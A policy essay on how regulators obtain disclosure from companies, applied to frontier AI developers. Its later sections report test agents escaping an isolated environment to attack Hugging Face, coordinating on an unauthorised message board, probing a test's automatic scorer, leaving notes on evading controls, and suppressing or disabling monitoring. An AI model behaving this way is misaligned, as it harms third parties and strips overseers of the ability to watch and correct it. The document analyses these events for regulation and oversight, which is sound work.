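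Insurers can ask questions and refuse cover to anyone who won't answer. Under Britain's Insurance Act 2015, a business that deliberately conceals an important risk can lose its cover altogether. This puts strong pressure to disclose on companies that need insurance, but less on those that can do without it.

Parliaments can summon witnesses, though usually only within their own borders. In 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, repeatedly declined to appear before a committee of the House of Commons. That November the head of a software company that was suing Facebook brought internal Facebook documents to London. The committee learned of his visit, and Parliament's serjeant at arms went to his hotel. The company head handed over the documents after hearing that he could be fined or imprisoned.

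Courts can bring out more information. Minnesota's lawsuit against the tobacco industry, settled in 1998, made tens of millions of pages of internal documents public. Competitors can also sue over deceptive claims under a US statute, the Lanham Act. In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled that the juice company Pom Wonderful could use the act to challenge Coca-Cola's label for a pomegranate drink, though a jury later decided for Coca-Cola.

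All of these people can impose a consequence for silence or falsehood, so they show only that someone other than the regulator can hold that power. They also choose their own targets, for their own reasons. Minnesota wanted to recover the cost of treating smokers, and Pom wanted to sell juice. A regulator can rely on outside sanctions only to the extent that it can trigger them, for example by publishing a fact that makes investors sell.

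Congress designed the US Toxics Release Inventory to make factories disclose their pollution without limiting it. It created the inventory in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Factories above a certain size must report every year how many pounds of each listed chemical they release. A factory can legally release a large amount as long as it reports the amount and complies with other laws.

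Investors reacted when the government published the first emissions figures in June 1989. James Hamilton's "Pollution as News" (1995) found that, on the day of publication, the market value of 436 listed companies that had to report was on average $4.1 million lower than the wider market's movement would have predicted. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen's "Information as Regulation" (1997) found that the companies whose shares had fallen most later cut their emissions more than others in their industries.

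Reported releases fell by nearly half nationwide between 1988 and 1999, but part of that fall came from changes in reporting rather than lower releases. Lori Bennear estimated in 2008 that up to 40% of the decline in Massachusetts might have come from factories that dropped below the reporting threshold and no longer had to file. In 2006, Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton compared the reports with readings from the Environmental Protection Agency's air monitors and found that large reported reductions did not always match the measured concentrations. Other environmental laws also became stricter in those years.

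The inventory is therefore moderate evidence that publicity changes conduct, but it isn't evidence that a regulator can obtain the figures without a sanction. A factory that doesn't file can face a penalty of up to $25,000 a day, and private citizens can sue it. In the best-known case, *Steel Company v. Citizens for a Better Environment* (1998), a Chicago manufacturer that had filed nothing for years sent in all its overdue forms after an environmental group gave notice that it would sue. The Supreme Court then threw the case out because there was nothing left for a court order to remedy.

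Many factories failed to report despite these penalties, and as with clinical trials, the reason was often not deliberate evasion. In a 1996 article, John Brehm and James Hamilton found that ignorance of the law better explained violations in Minnesota.

Publicizing one company's penalties can also affect companies that have not been penalized. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, studied press releases from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). In 2009 the agency began issuing one whenever the penalties from an inspection exceeded about $40,000. It sent them to local newspapers and trade publications but did not announce the rule. A workplace with penalties of $41,000 is probably much like one with penalties of $39,000, so Johnson could compare what happened at nearby workplaces after cases just above and just below the cutoff.

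After a press release, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres. Those workplaces also had fewer serious accidents. Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to prevent as many violations as one press release. This estimate is less secure than the main result, since the draft by Johnson (2017) put the figure at 40 or more.

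The improvement occurred only where unions were strong. Workers elsewhere presumably read the same news but had less power to demand changes. Employees can also respond by reporting what they know. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators' Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, used the same cut-off and found that whistleblower tips rose by about 15% at nearby workplaces in the same industry. The rise was larger in counties with stronger legal protection for employees.

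OSHA issued these press releases only after inspectors had entered a workplace and imposed a large penalty, so they supplemented sanctions rather than replacing them. Johnson acknowledges that some managers may have reacted to the evidence that the agency was inspecting and fining, as well as to the prospect of embarrassment. In support, he cites a 2005 study of environmental inspections by Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward, which found that inspections ending in a fine substantially reduced violations across the whole state, while those without a fine had no detectable effect.

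### Whether punishment reduces candour

Some people object that a power to punish makes disclosure worse, and they usually cite aviation. On 1 December 1974 a Trans World Airlines (TWA) jet hit a mountain on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made nearly the same mistake at the same airport and survived. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

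The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme in 1975 so that safety warnings would reach everyone. Pilots did not trust it, because the FAA could also suspend their licences. In 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over the collection of reports. NASA removes names and other identifying details before analysing or sharing a report. The scheme, called the Aviation Safety Reporting System, has since received more than two million reports.

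NASA could not have offered pilots much protection by itself. The FAA promises not to use the reports as evidence against the people who file them, except in cases of accidents and crimes. It also waives the fine or suspension for a pilot who broke a rule unintentionally, filed a report within ten days and has had a clean record for the previous five years. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude knows that a controller may have seen it on radar, and so has a reason to file a report in case the FAA pursues the violation.

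This waiver is a reward, but like a safe harbour it would be worthless if the FAA had no penalty to waive. Under a separate programme, the FAA normally forgoes a fine if an airline reports its own violation before the agency finds out, and then corrects it. Denmark's amnesty for air traffic controllers and the US Environmental Protection Agency's leniency towards self-reporting companies also depended on penalties the government could otherwise have imposed.

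People sometimes report safety problems for reasons other than fear of penalties. Britain has had a confidential aviation reporting scheme, now called CHIRP and run by an independent charity, since 1982. It can't offer anyone immunity, but pilots, controllers and cabin crew still use it because they have a personal interest in safe flying and trust the charity to keep their names secret. Some employees of AI developers may be willing to report for similar reasons. A company has a weaker interest in reporting its own failures, and there are so few frontier developers that removing the name from a report would seldom hide which company it concerned.

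Confidential reporting also lacks much of what accountability requires. NASA can learn from a report that crews misread a certain chart, but nobody can use the anonymous version to make a particular pilot explain a decision. The FAA has its own investigators for that. People report most candidly to a body that will not pass their reports to a prosecutor, but dividing a regulator's powers works only if the official who can punish learns what the other official knows. Aviation rules address this conflict by protecting people who report honest mistakes, but not crimes or deliberate violations, and by making accident reports compulsory.

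The objection is therefore a good reason to be lenient towards a company that confesses, but it does not show that a regulator can do without penalties.

### What carries over to a handful of AI developers

Each of the four disclosure schemes depended on circumstances that a regulator of frontier AI may not enjoy.

| Scheme | What made it work, as far as it did | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| UK modern slavery statements | Anyone can count which companies have published one | Outsiders can count published frameworks just as easily, but find their content as hard to judge |
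| US clinical-trial results | A public registry lists each trial before its results are due | No public register lists the tests that developers run, so a missing result leaves no gap |
| US Toxics Release Inventory | Factories report in pounds, and air monitors provide some check | Developers share no unit of risk, and nobody outside monitors their internal models |
| US workplace-safety press releases | Inspectors can enter, local papers carry the news, and unions can act on it | News of a penalty would reach every developer, but few regulators could have found the violation |

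The lack of a register like the one for clinical trials matters most. If a sponsor hides a trial's results, any researcher can find the overdue entry, and the FDA can write to the sponsor. A developer that finds a dangerous ability in an unreleased model leaves no such record. Under the American state laws, researchers could count the quarterly summaries, but not the assessments that those summaries omit.

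An AI regulator has some advantages. OSHA and its state counterparts inspected less than 1% of American workplaces in 2016, which is why the effect on neighbours was so valuable. A regulator with only a few frontier developers to watch could question all of them every month. Large trial sponsors with experienced staff complied far better than small ones, and the biggest AI developers have plenty of lawyers. They are unlikely to forget a deadline or not know the law, so a regulator could more reasonably treat their silence as deliberate. Their engineers seldom belong to unions, but rivals are eager to hire them, which gives them some of the bargaining power that Johnson found necessary.

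The small number of firms also makes the average compliance rate a poor guide. If 90% of listed companies publish a modern slavery statement, a campaigner can reasonably call that a partial success. A regulator concerned with catastrophe needs the report from the one developer that has lost control of a model, and cooperation from the others doesn't replace that report. If five developers each have one serious incident, and each independently has a 90% chance of reporting it, the regulator has only a 59% chance of hearing about all five.

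None of the four studies measured disclosure of facts that could threaten a company's main product. A chemical company that reported a large release lost some market value but kept selling chemicals. A developer that admitted its best model had deceived the company's safety team might have to delay the product on which its next funding round depends. The cost of disclosure, D, would then be far larger than in any of these studies, and compliance could be lower than they suggest.

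### The version of the argument that survives

A regulator that cannot sanction or reward companies can still obtain more than they would have volunteered, so the original conclusion that it cannot is too strong. Companies publish some things because the law requires them to. A regulator can also obtain facts that companies omitted through carelessness by reminding them. And it can ask every company the same question in public, which makes it more embarrassing to stay silent and less damaging to answer candidly.

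The argument holds for a narrower class of facts, those whose disclosure would hurt the developer more than silence and that outsiders don't know it has. Reminders don't help, because the developer hasn't forgotten. Outsiders can't infer anything from its silence either, because they don't know there was something to report. A regulator cannot count on receiving such facts unless someone can punish concealment or reward disclosure, and has some chance of discovering the concealment. Test results on unreleased models and incidents inside a developer's own network often belong to this class, and they are also the facts that the frontier AI laws most need to bring out.

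This version requires less power than the original argument seemed to. A court or another agency can hold the power to sanction, as happens when US accident investigators enforce a subpoena. A reward, such as the approval that drug companies seek, can take the place of a penalty. The sanction can also apply only to the failure to disclose. Congress obtained figures on toxic releases by penalising factories that failed to report, without limiting what they released. The FDA's warning letters suggest that officials may rarely have to impose sanctions, at least while companies believe that they would.

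## What disclosure and sanction have achieved with AI developers so far

AI developers made most of their safety promises before any law required them to, so the early record shows what they disclosed when no official could penalize them for withholding information. Cases from February 2026 onward also involve a statute with penalties, subpoenas and a lawsuit by the state of California.

### Promises that nobody could enforce

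In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Nine more companies joined over the next year. The commitments included testing models for dangers before release, protecting unreleased weights and reporting publicly on what the models could do.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept these promises. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A zero means that the researchers found no published evidence, so outsiders can't tell whether a company protects its weights poorly or protects them well and withholds the details to avoid helping thieves.

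The *2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored companies on 100 indicators of what they publish about their training data, computing power, risks and effects. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Some of the fall may come from changes to the indicators and the list of companies, so it is weak evidence that any one developer became more secretive. The spread between companies is better evidence, because they were all scored on the same indicators in the same year. It shows that voluntary disclosure varies widely between companies.

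Developers can also keep a promise to publish by releasing a document with little in it. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers promised to publish safety frameworks, and twelve had done so by late 2025. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best part of every rival's framework would still have scored only 52%. The criteria are demanding, and young companies might reasonably fall short of the standards of nuclear power or aviation. Even so, SB 53 later required developers to publish and follow frameworks of this kind, so the law started with weak ones.

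### What the British institute gets to see

The UK AI Security Institute has obtained more than any of these studies could, though it took time. Several developers agreed at a summit in November 2023 that governments should test their models before release. In April 2024 Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had allowed the institute anything close to pre-release testing. By the end of the year the British and American institutes had jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

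In September 2025 OpenAI said it had given the institute deeper access, including unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some protections removed, and the reasoning of its automated misuse monitors. The institute's staff sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI changed its systems in response to some of them. None of the American state laws entitles an official to this kind of material.

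In return the company received skilled testing, which is a good incentive for a developer that wants to know the results but a weaker one for a developer in a hurry. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises by publishing the safety document for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after releasing the model in March. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments, and anyone who disagreed had no penalty to impose.

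Access to a model also leaves out much of what happens at the company. A tester can find out that a model can break into a server, but would need the developer's logs to learn whether the developer's own agents have already done so.

### Promises withdrawn and promises renewed

In 2023, Anthropic pledged in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to pause development if its safeguards fell behind the dangers of its models. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped this pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In place of the pledge, the new policy commits Anthropic to disclosure through published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

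SB 53, the California law that penalises a large developer for breaking its own framework, had been in force for less than eight weeks and did not clearly cover this pledge. In December 2025 Anthropic had published a separate document to comply with the law and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. A developer can thus keep its strongest commitments in a document that no official can enforce. Even if the pledge had been in the compliance document, Anthropic could have removed it by publishing the change and a justification.

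On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which relies on voluntary promises, as the White House did in 2023. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no legal force, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). The accord is too recent for its results to be judged. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* noted on 2 October that the companies began adopting it just as regulators' formal inquiries were multiplying.

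### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of SB 53 came about five weeks after it took effect. In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach the "high" risk level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. At that level, the framework calls for extra safeguards to stop a model from deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without these safeguards. If it did, OpenAI broke its own framework and therefore violated SB 53.

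OpenAI denied this. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report that came with the model. OpenAI reads the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model combines high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI's tests and its internal Safety Advisory Group had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex.

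Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that he had read the documents and did not find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project added that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global rankings for completing tasks alone. It also argued that a company that finds its own rules unclear should clarify them before releasing a model. OpenAI conceded that it had no definitive measure of long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests.

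Calvin's objection is about the framework's wording, so a judge could settle it by reading the framework. The disagreement about autonomy is harder to settle because it depends on tests that OpenAI designed and ran. An official would need the test results and someone able to interpret them, and SB 53 provides neither. SB 53 does require developers to publish and justify material changes to their frameworks, but a developer that says it has only clarified its old wording can argue that it changed nothing.

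California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No public enforcement appears to have followed, though a confidential inquiry remains possible. In the autumn, his office listed its work on AI in a press release about a different OpenAI case. The list included an inquiry into sexual images made with xAI's Grok, two legal advisories and a letter to twelve AI companies, but nothing about GPT-5.3-Codex.

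The watchdog asked a question in public, and OpenAI gave a fairly detailed answer within days. It had reason to, because a new statute was in force and a reporter was asking. But nobody with authority has said publicly whether the answer was good enough, so other developers are free to read their own frameworks the same way.

### How the Hugging Face attack became public

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, using agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a more capable, unreleased model. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from pursuing dangerous cyber activity, and relied on an isolated test environment to contain the agents. The agents escaped through a software vulnerability, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

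Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its own systems, reported it to the FBI and published a technical account, in which it counted more than 17,000 actions by the attackers. OpenAI learned only afterwards that its agents were responsible. It announced the incident on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face had gone public.

By then OpenAI had little to gain from silence, because another company already had the evidence and good reason to investigate. The announcement is therefore weak evidence of whether OpenAI would have reported an escape that nobody else had noticed. The statutory duty might not have compelled it to, because California normally requires a report of an intrusion that injures no one only if the model also deceived its developer. Any report OpenAI did file with the state would be confidential.

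OpenAI later disclosed much more. On 26 August it published a technical report, and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published an independent one. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Hugging Face could not have established this itself, because it could see what reached its servers but not what the agents had written to one another.

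METR also corrected early reports that the agents were trying to steal the answers to their test. It concluded that they had mainly been trying to work out how the test's automatic scorer operated. Outsiders who relied on press coverage in July and August had one of the central facts wrong, or at least oversimplified.

### The states begin to ask

Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to Altman on 3 August, before the reports came out (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They had no files of their own and drew almost entirely on news articles and on what Hugging Face and OpenAI had published. They cited press accounts of earlier warnings, including an agent that had left notes on how later agents could escape the company's controls, and tests in which monitoring systems had been disconnected.

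They demanded that OpenAI preserve records in eleven categories, from its discovery of the attack to any earlier intrusion by one of its models. They also demanded that it protect employees who reported unlawful or harmful activity, and that it stop all internal tests that prompted models to pursue advanced attacks until it could show that it could run them safely.

These demands differed in legal force. A court can punish a company for destroying evidence it should have kept, so OpenAI had good reason to preserve its records. The demand to protect employees partly restated existing law. The demand to stop the tests was the most important for public safety but the weakest in law, because the attorneys general could not order a halt themselves and would have had to persuade a judge. They also did not ask OpenAI to hand over the records, so the letter could not by itself produce new information.

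One of the fifteen went further later that month. The Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced an inquiry into whether OpenAI had broken the state's consumer protection laws. The accompanying *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) ordered the company to appear and to produce documents. Alabama has no frontier AI law, so it used its Deceptive Trade Practices Act, which lets it investigate misleading claims about AI safety much as it would misleading claims about other products.

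States had already been using such laws against OpenAI's products. In June a group of states opened an inquiry into harm to ChatGPT's users, and OpenAI promised to respond "constructively", according to Fortune (2026). By November at least eight states were suing OpenAI over ChatGPT.

### California's investigation

Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served an investigative subpoena at the end of the month. His office asked about cybersecurity incidents and risks across OpenAI's models, not just the one attack. It also invited anyone with information about such incidents to come forward, which was sensible because an investigator otherwise depends on the company for documents. An OpenAI spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company looked forward to continuing to work with the Attorney General and would provide information about the incident and its response.

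California and OpenAI disagree about what happened next. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, alleges that OpenAI "thwarted" the investigation. The state had asked about "the full universe of incidents known to the company", and says OpenAI sent back some public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders that described selected incidents in general terms.

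The state alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This is close to the kind of information that a regulator without sanctions could not count on receiving, because it embarrasses the company and few outsiders could have known that such a count existed. The state does not make clear whether OpenAI gave the figure in response to a subpoena or less formally, but the office that received it could issue subpoenas and sue.

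Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", and his office described it as "one of at least 80 cyber incidents", according to The Vanguard USA. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that the number comes from OpenAI's own count of losses of control. Nobody has confirmed 80 separate attacks. Some of the agents may have done no more than reach a website they were meant to be blocked from, while others may have done serious damage. The state says it has not received the details needed to tell these cases apart.

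In OpenAI's response, Pusateri said the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, with a detailed technical report, an independent report it had commissioned, notices to affected organisations and stronger safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA. He promised further cooperation with Bonta's office and complained that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified.

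Both accounts could be accurate. OpenAI may have published an unusual amount about one attack while telling the state little about dozens of other incidents. The state says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about those incidents.

OpenAI also has ordinary reasons for caution. Technical details of an escape could help someone repeat it, and anything the company hands over could become evidence against it. In October it voluntarily revealed that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, and Bonta cites that disclosure in the complaint, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). This gives other developers a reason not to disclose similar discoveries. Aviation regulators reduce this deterrent by protecting people who report honest mistakes, but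 California has no equivalent for AI companies.

### What the lawsuit claims and seeks

The suit names two defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, and makes two claims. Neither is a claim for penalties under SB 53.

The state brings its first claim under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested dangerous models under strict control and constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's systems. It also alleges that the agents' intrusions were themselves unlawful practices. A plaintiff can show that a practice was unlawful by proving a breach of almost any other statute, so the state could still bring SB 53 into the case to support this claim.

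The second claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning something that interferes with the safety or comfort of a whole community, such as a polluted river or a blocked road. The state argues that unsafe testing threatens anyone whose computer is connected to the internet, and that this potential harm outweighs the tests' social value.

The state's choice of the Unfair Competition Law over SB 53 is understandable. SB 53 penalises false statements about catastrophic risk, whereas the older law covers misleading statements about safety in general and lets a judge order a company to change its practices. But the state alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, and SB 53 penalises that failure if those policies are part of its published framework. A claim under SB 53 would have given a court a chance to decide how specific a framework must be before a developer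 can be found to have broken it.

Bonta is seeking injunctions, the return of money gained through unfair practices, the surrender of profits, and a civil penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The orders would require OpenAI to install monitoring systems and secure its testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*.

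The size of the penalty depends on how the court counts violations. If it treated 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each defendant, the two would owe $400,000 together, less than half of a single maximum fine under SB 53. If it counted one violation for each of a million users who had read a misleading assurance, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion. The profits and court orders at stake may matter more than the fines. An order to secure the test environment would address the danger directly.

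Public nuisance is the less predictable claim. California used it against makers of lead paint, who agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million after nearly two decades of litigation. But in 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, holding that nuisance law did not cover the marketing of a legal product. OpenAI can argue that the state wants a judge to write safety rules that the legislature declined to write. The state can answer that the danger came from the company's own activity on its own computers, which is more like a factory leak than customers misusing a product.

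No court has ruled on either claim. OpenAI accepts that its agents attacked Hugging Face, but has not accepted that the attack was foreseeable or that the company misled anyone or obstructed the investigation.

A private suit goes further than Bonta's. Public Citizen and other non-profit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX a few days before he filed and asked for a suspension of further AI development, according to the Russian trade site Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*, which relays a report by the American outlet MediaPost.

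### Parliaments and regulators abroad

Bonta also alleges that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. Australia's parliament has held a hearing on the portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Unlike readers of a published report, members at a hearing can follow up a vague answer at once and in public. Refusing to answer can be contempt, for which either house may fine a company up to A$25,000 or imprison a person for up to six months. These powers are hard to use against an executive who stays in San Francisco. A committee also can't fine a developer for the intrusion itself, so it can secure at most an explanation.

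The European Commission can fine companies that give poor answers to its questions. In March 2024, under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms, it asked Microsoft about the risks of generative AI features in the Bing search engine. Microsoft's reply left out internal documents and data that the Commission wanted. In May the Commission issued a legally binding request with a ten-day deadline, and warned that it could fine Microsoft up to 1% of its annual turnover for incomplete or misleading answers. Such replies are confidential, so outsiders can't compare the second with the first. Since August 2026, the AI Act has given the Commission a similar power over developers of general-purpose models, backed by larger fines.

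A developer can respond quickly when it stands to lose a market, as OpenAI did in Italy. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country. Within a month, the company had published clearer information about how it used personal data, added a form for objecting to that use, and introduced an age check. The authority then let the service return.

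The same authority had less success with the Chinese developer DeepSeek in January 2025. It asked what personal data the company's chatbot collected, and DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority called the answer completely insufficient and ordered a block two days after its first request. The block gave Italian users some protection, but the authority still did not have its answers. Threatening to exclude a company leads it to disclose information only if it values the market enough to stay.

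The US Federal Trade Commission has obtained documents without threatening to punish any conduct. In January 2024 it ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to describe their investments in and partnerships with one another. A year later its staff published a report on terms the companies had mostly kept private, such as the cloud providers' shares of revenue and their partners' commitments to spend the invested money on the providers' computers. The agency could ask for contracts by type because the companies knew which ones they had signed. Records of safety incidents are harder to request because the agency must first suspect that the incidents happened.

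### How each fact came out

The Hugging Face case offers the best comparison of voluntary and compelled disclosure, because both concerned the same company within five months.

| What became known | How it came out | Status at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | The victim detected it; OpenAI confirmed its role | OpenAI accepts this |
| About 700 agents took part | METR investigated independently | Outside finding |
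| Internal agents suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring | OpenAI published it | The company's own account |
| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing | OpenAI told the Attorney General, who made it public | The state's account of an admission; not 80 confirmed attacks |
| What happened in most of those cases | The state demanded it by subpoena | Not supplied, according to the state |
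| OpenAI misled the public and obstructed the investigation | The state alleges it in court | Untested and disputed |

Voluntary disclosure produced the fullest explanations. METR's findings about how the agents organised themselves are more useful to other developers than anything the state has obtained, but they concern an attack that the victim had already exposed. The investigation produced a number that changed the apparent scale of the problem, with hardly any explanation.

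OpenAI's publications were also less voluntary than they look. By the time its main report appeared, fifteen attorneys general had told it to preserve its records and at least one had opened an investigation, which gave it a reason to publish its own version first. Nobody can say how much OpenAI would have released, or whether it would have told California about the 80 cases, if no official had been able to sue.

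The subpoenas have not yet had their full effect. If a recipient refuses to comply, a California official has to ask a judge to order compliance, and the recipient faces punishment only if it disobeys that order. The lawsuit also lets the state demand the same records and question witnesses under oath, unless a settlement ends the case first.

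## Models in which a public agency approves, licenses or supervises

California is trying to obtain OpenAI's incident records months after the attack on Hugging Face, and it may need a judge to enforce its subpoenas. A legislature could instead require developers to satisfy a public agency before they release a model, before they train one, or throughout their work. All three arrangements exist in other industries, and each has advocates for extending it to frontier AI.

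| Model | What the company discloses | Who decides | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval, as for new drugs | Test results for one product | The agency, product by product | The product stays off the market |
| Licensing, as for banks and power stations | Evidence that the company meets standing conditions | The agency, company by company | The company loses its permission to operate |
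| Resident supervision, as for the largest banks | Whatever supervisors ask to see | The supervisors, as problems arise | Orders of increasing severity, up to a halt |

Some industries combine them. A large American bank needs a licence and also has a permanent team of examiners.

### Approval before release

In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine for throat infections after checking its flavour, appearance and smell. It contained a poison used in antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) recounts that Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence of safety before they sold a new drug. If the FDA did not object within 60 days, the company could start selling. Amendments in 1962 reversed this default, so a new drug now needs the FDA's approval.

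A company first studies a drug's toxicity and dosing, then tests it on people in several phases, the last of which can involve thousands of patients. It submits all the results to the FDA, where a team of experts has 6 to 10 months to decide whether to approve the drug. During that time, inspectors can investigate the company's claims.

An approval requirement gives a company a much stronger reason to disclose than a fine does. In the condition for disclosure given earlier, S is the sanction for silence and p is the chance of receiving it. An agency can see when an application lacks a required test and refuse it, so p is 1, and S is everything the company would have earned from the product. Suppose a model would earn $2 billion, and an honest test of its ability to carry out cyberattacks would oblige the developer to spend $400 million on safeguards. A $1 million fine would not persuade the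 developer to report the result, but the loss of $2 billion would.

The incentive to report honestly fails when an honest result would make the agency refuse the model outright, because the developer loses the same $2 billion whether it reports the result or withholds it. It can profit only by falsifying the result or using the model without permission. If the agency discovers the lie and refuses the model, the developer is no worse off than if it had been honest, so the law needs a separate penalty for falsification and inspectors who can detect it. Salvador counts fraudulent test data and secret internal use among the main threats to an approval scheme.

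Requiring approval also puts the burden of proof on the company. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI conceded that it had no definitive measure of the model's long-range autonomy, but it still released the model. To penalise OpenAI, California would have to prove that the release broke the company's own framework. An approval agency could have treated the lack of a definitive measure as a reason to delay approval.

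Salvador's scheme for frontier AI follows the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) more closely than the FDA. A developer planning a training run above a high compute threshold would first apply for permission to train. It would describe the model, give a timetable, estimate how the model's abilities would grow, and let the agency verify its security. During training, the agency would list the requirements for release, and the developer would propose experiments to show that the model met each one. After training, the developer would run the experiments and the agency would check them. If satisfied with the results, the agency would issue a document setting the conditions of release and the safety measures that had to continue. The agency could also order a recall.

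Salvador (2024) argues that such an approval process works, citing as evidence that American commercial aviation had only two deaths since 2010. But this figure excludes the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes because they happened in Indonesia and Ethiopia. Boeing employees had deceived the FAA about that aircraft, and an approval process depends on the accuracy of the information the agency receives.

US policymakers have considered weaker and stronger forms of government review. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the White House was weighing an executive order to set up a working group of officials and industry executives. The group would have developed options for giving the government early access to new models so that it could vet them before release. This review would not necessarily have blocked a release, and Hatheway objects that a review without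 consequences isn't meaningful oversight. It would also have lacked the power to refuse approval, which makes drug companies complete their applications. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* (2026), a commentary that opposes creating new gatekeepers, says that Representative Josh Gottheimer wants mandatory government review of the most advanced models.

### Where approval fits frontier AI badly

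A clinical trial tests one defined product on people with one defined condition, and compares a preselected outcome with that of a control group. Nobody has an equivalent for a general-purpose model. The agency would need a complete list of dangers, which is hard to compile when the risks are new. On this difficulty, Salvador cites *An FDA for AI?* (2024), by Carson Ezell and Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist known for his work on the FDA. The agency would also need an experiment that could show the model was safe enough with respect to each danger.

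Even a good experiment reveals little about rare failures. If 3,000 independent trials produce no failure, a statistician can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000. At just under that rate, a side effect could harm nearly 1,000 of a drug's first million patients, and a model that answered a billion requests a day could fail nearly a million times daily. Unlike patients, some of the model's users would be searching for a request that defeats its safeguards. Frontier AI may also recognise a trial, which a drug can't do, and "read the check and plan around it," as Rosenbacke and colleagues put it.

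Salvador recommends that governments improve the tests and define the conditions for release before they introduce approval. This is sensible, but it postpones the scheme until researchers solve a problem they may not solve soon. An agency that started earlier would have to either demand proof that nobody could supply, which would amount to a ban, or accept weak tests and reassure the public without good reason. It could partly avoid this choice by first approving a model for a limited group of customers, then widening access as evidence accumulated.

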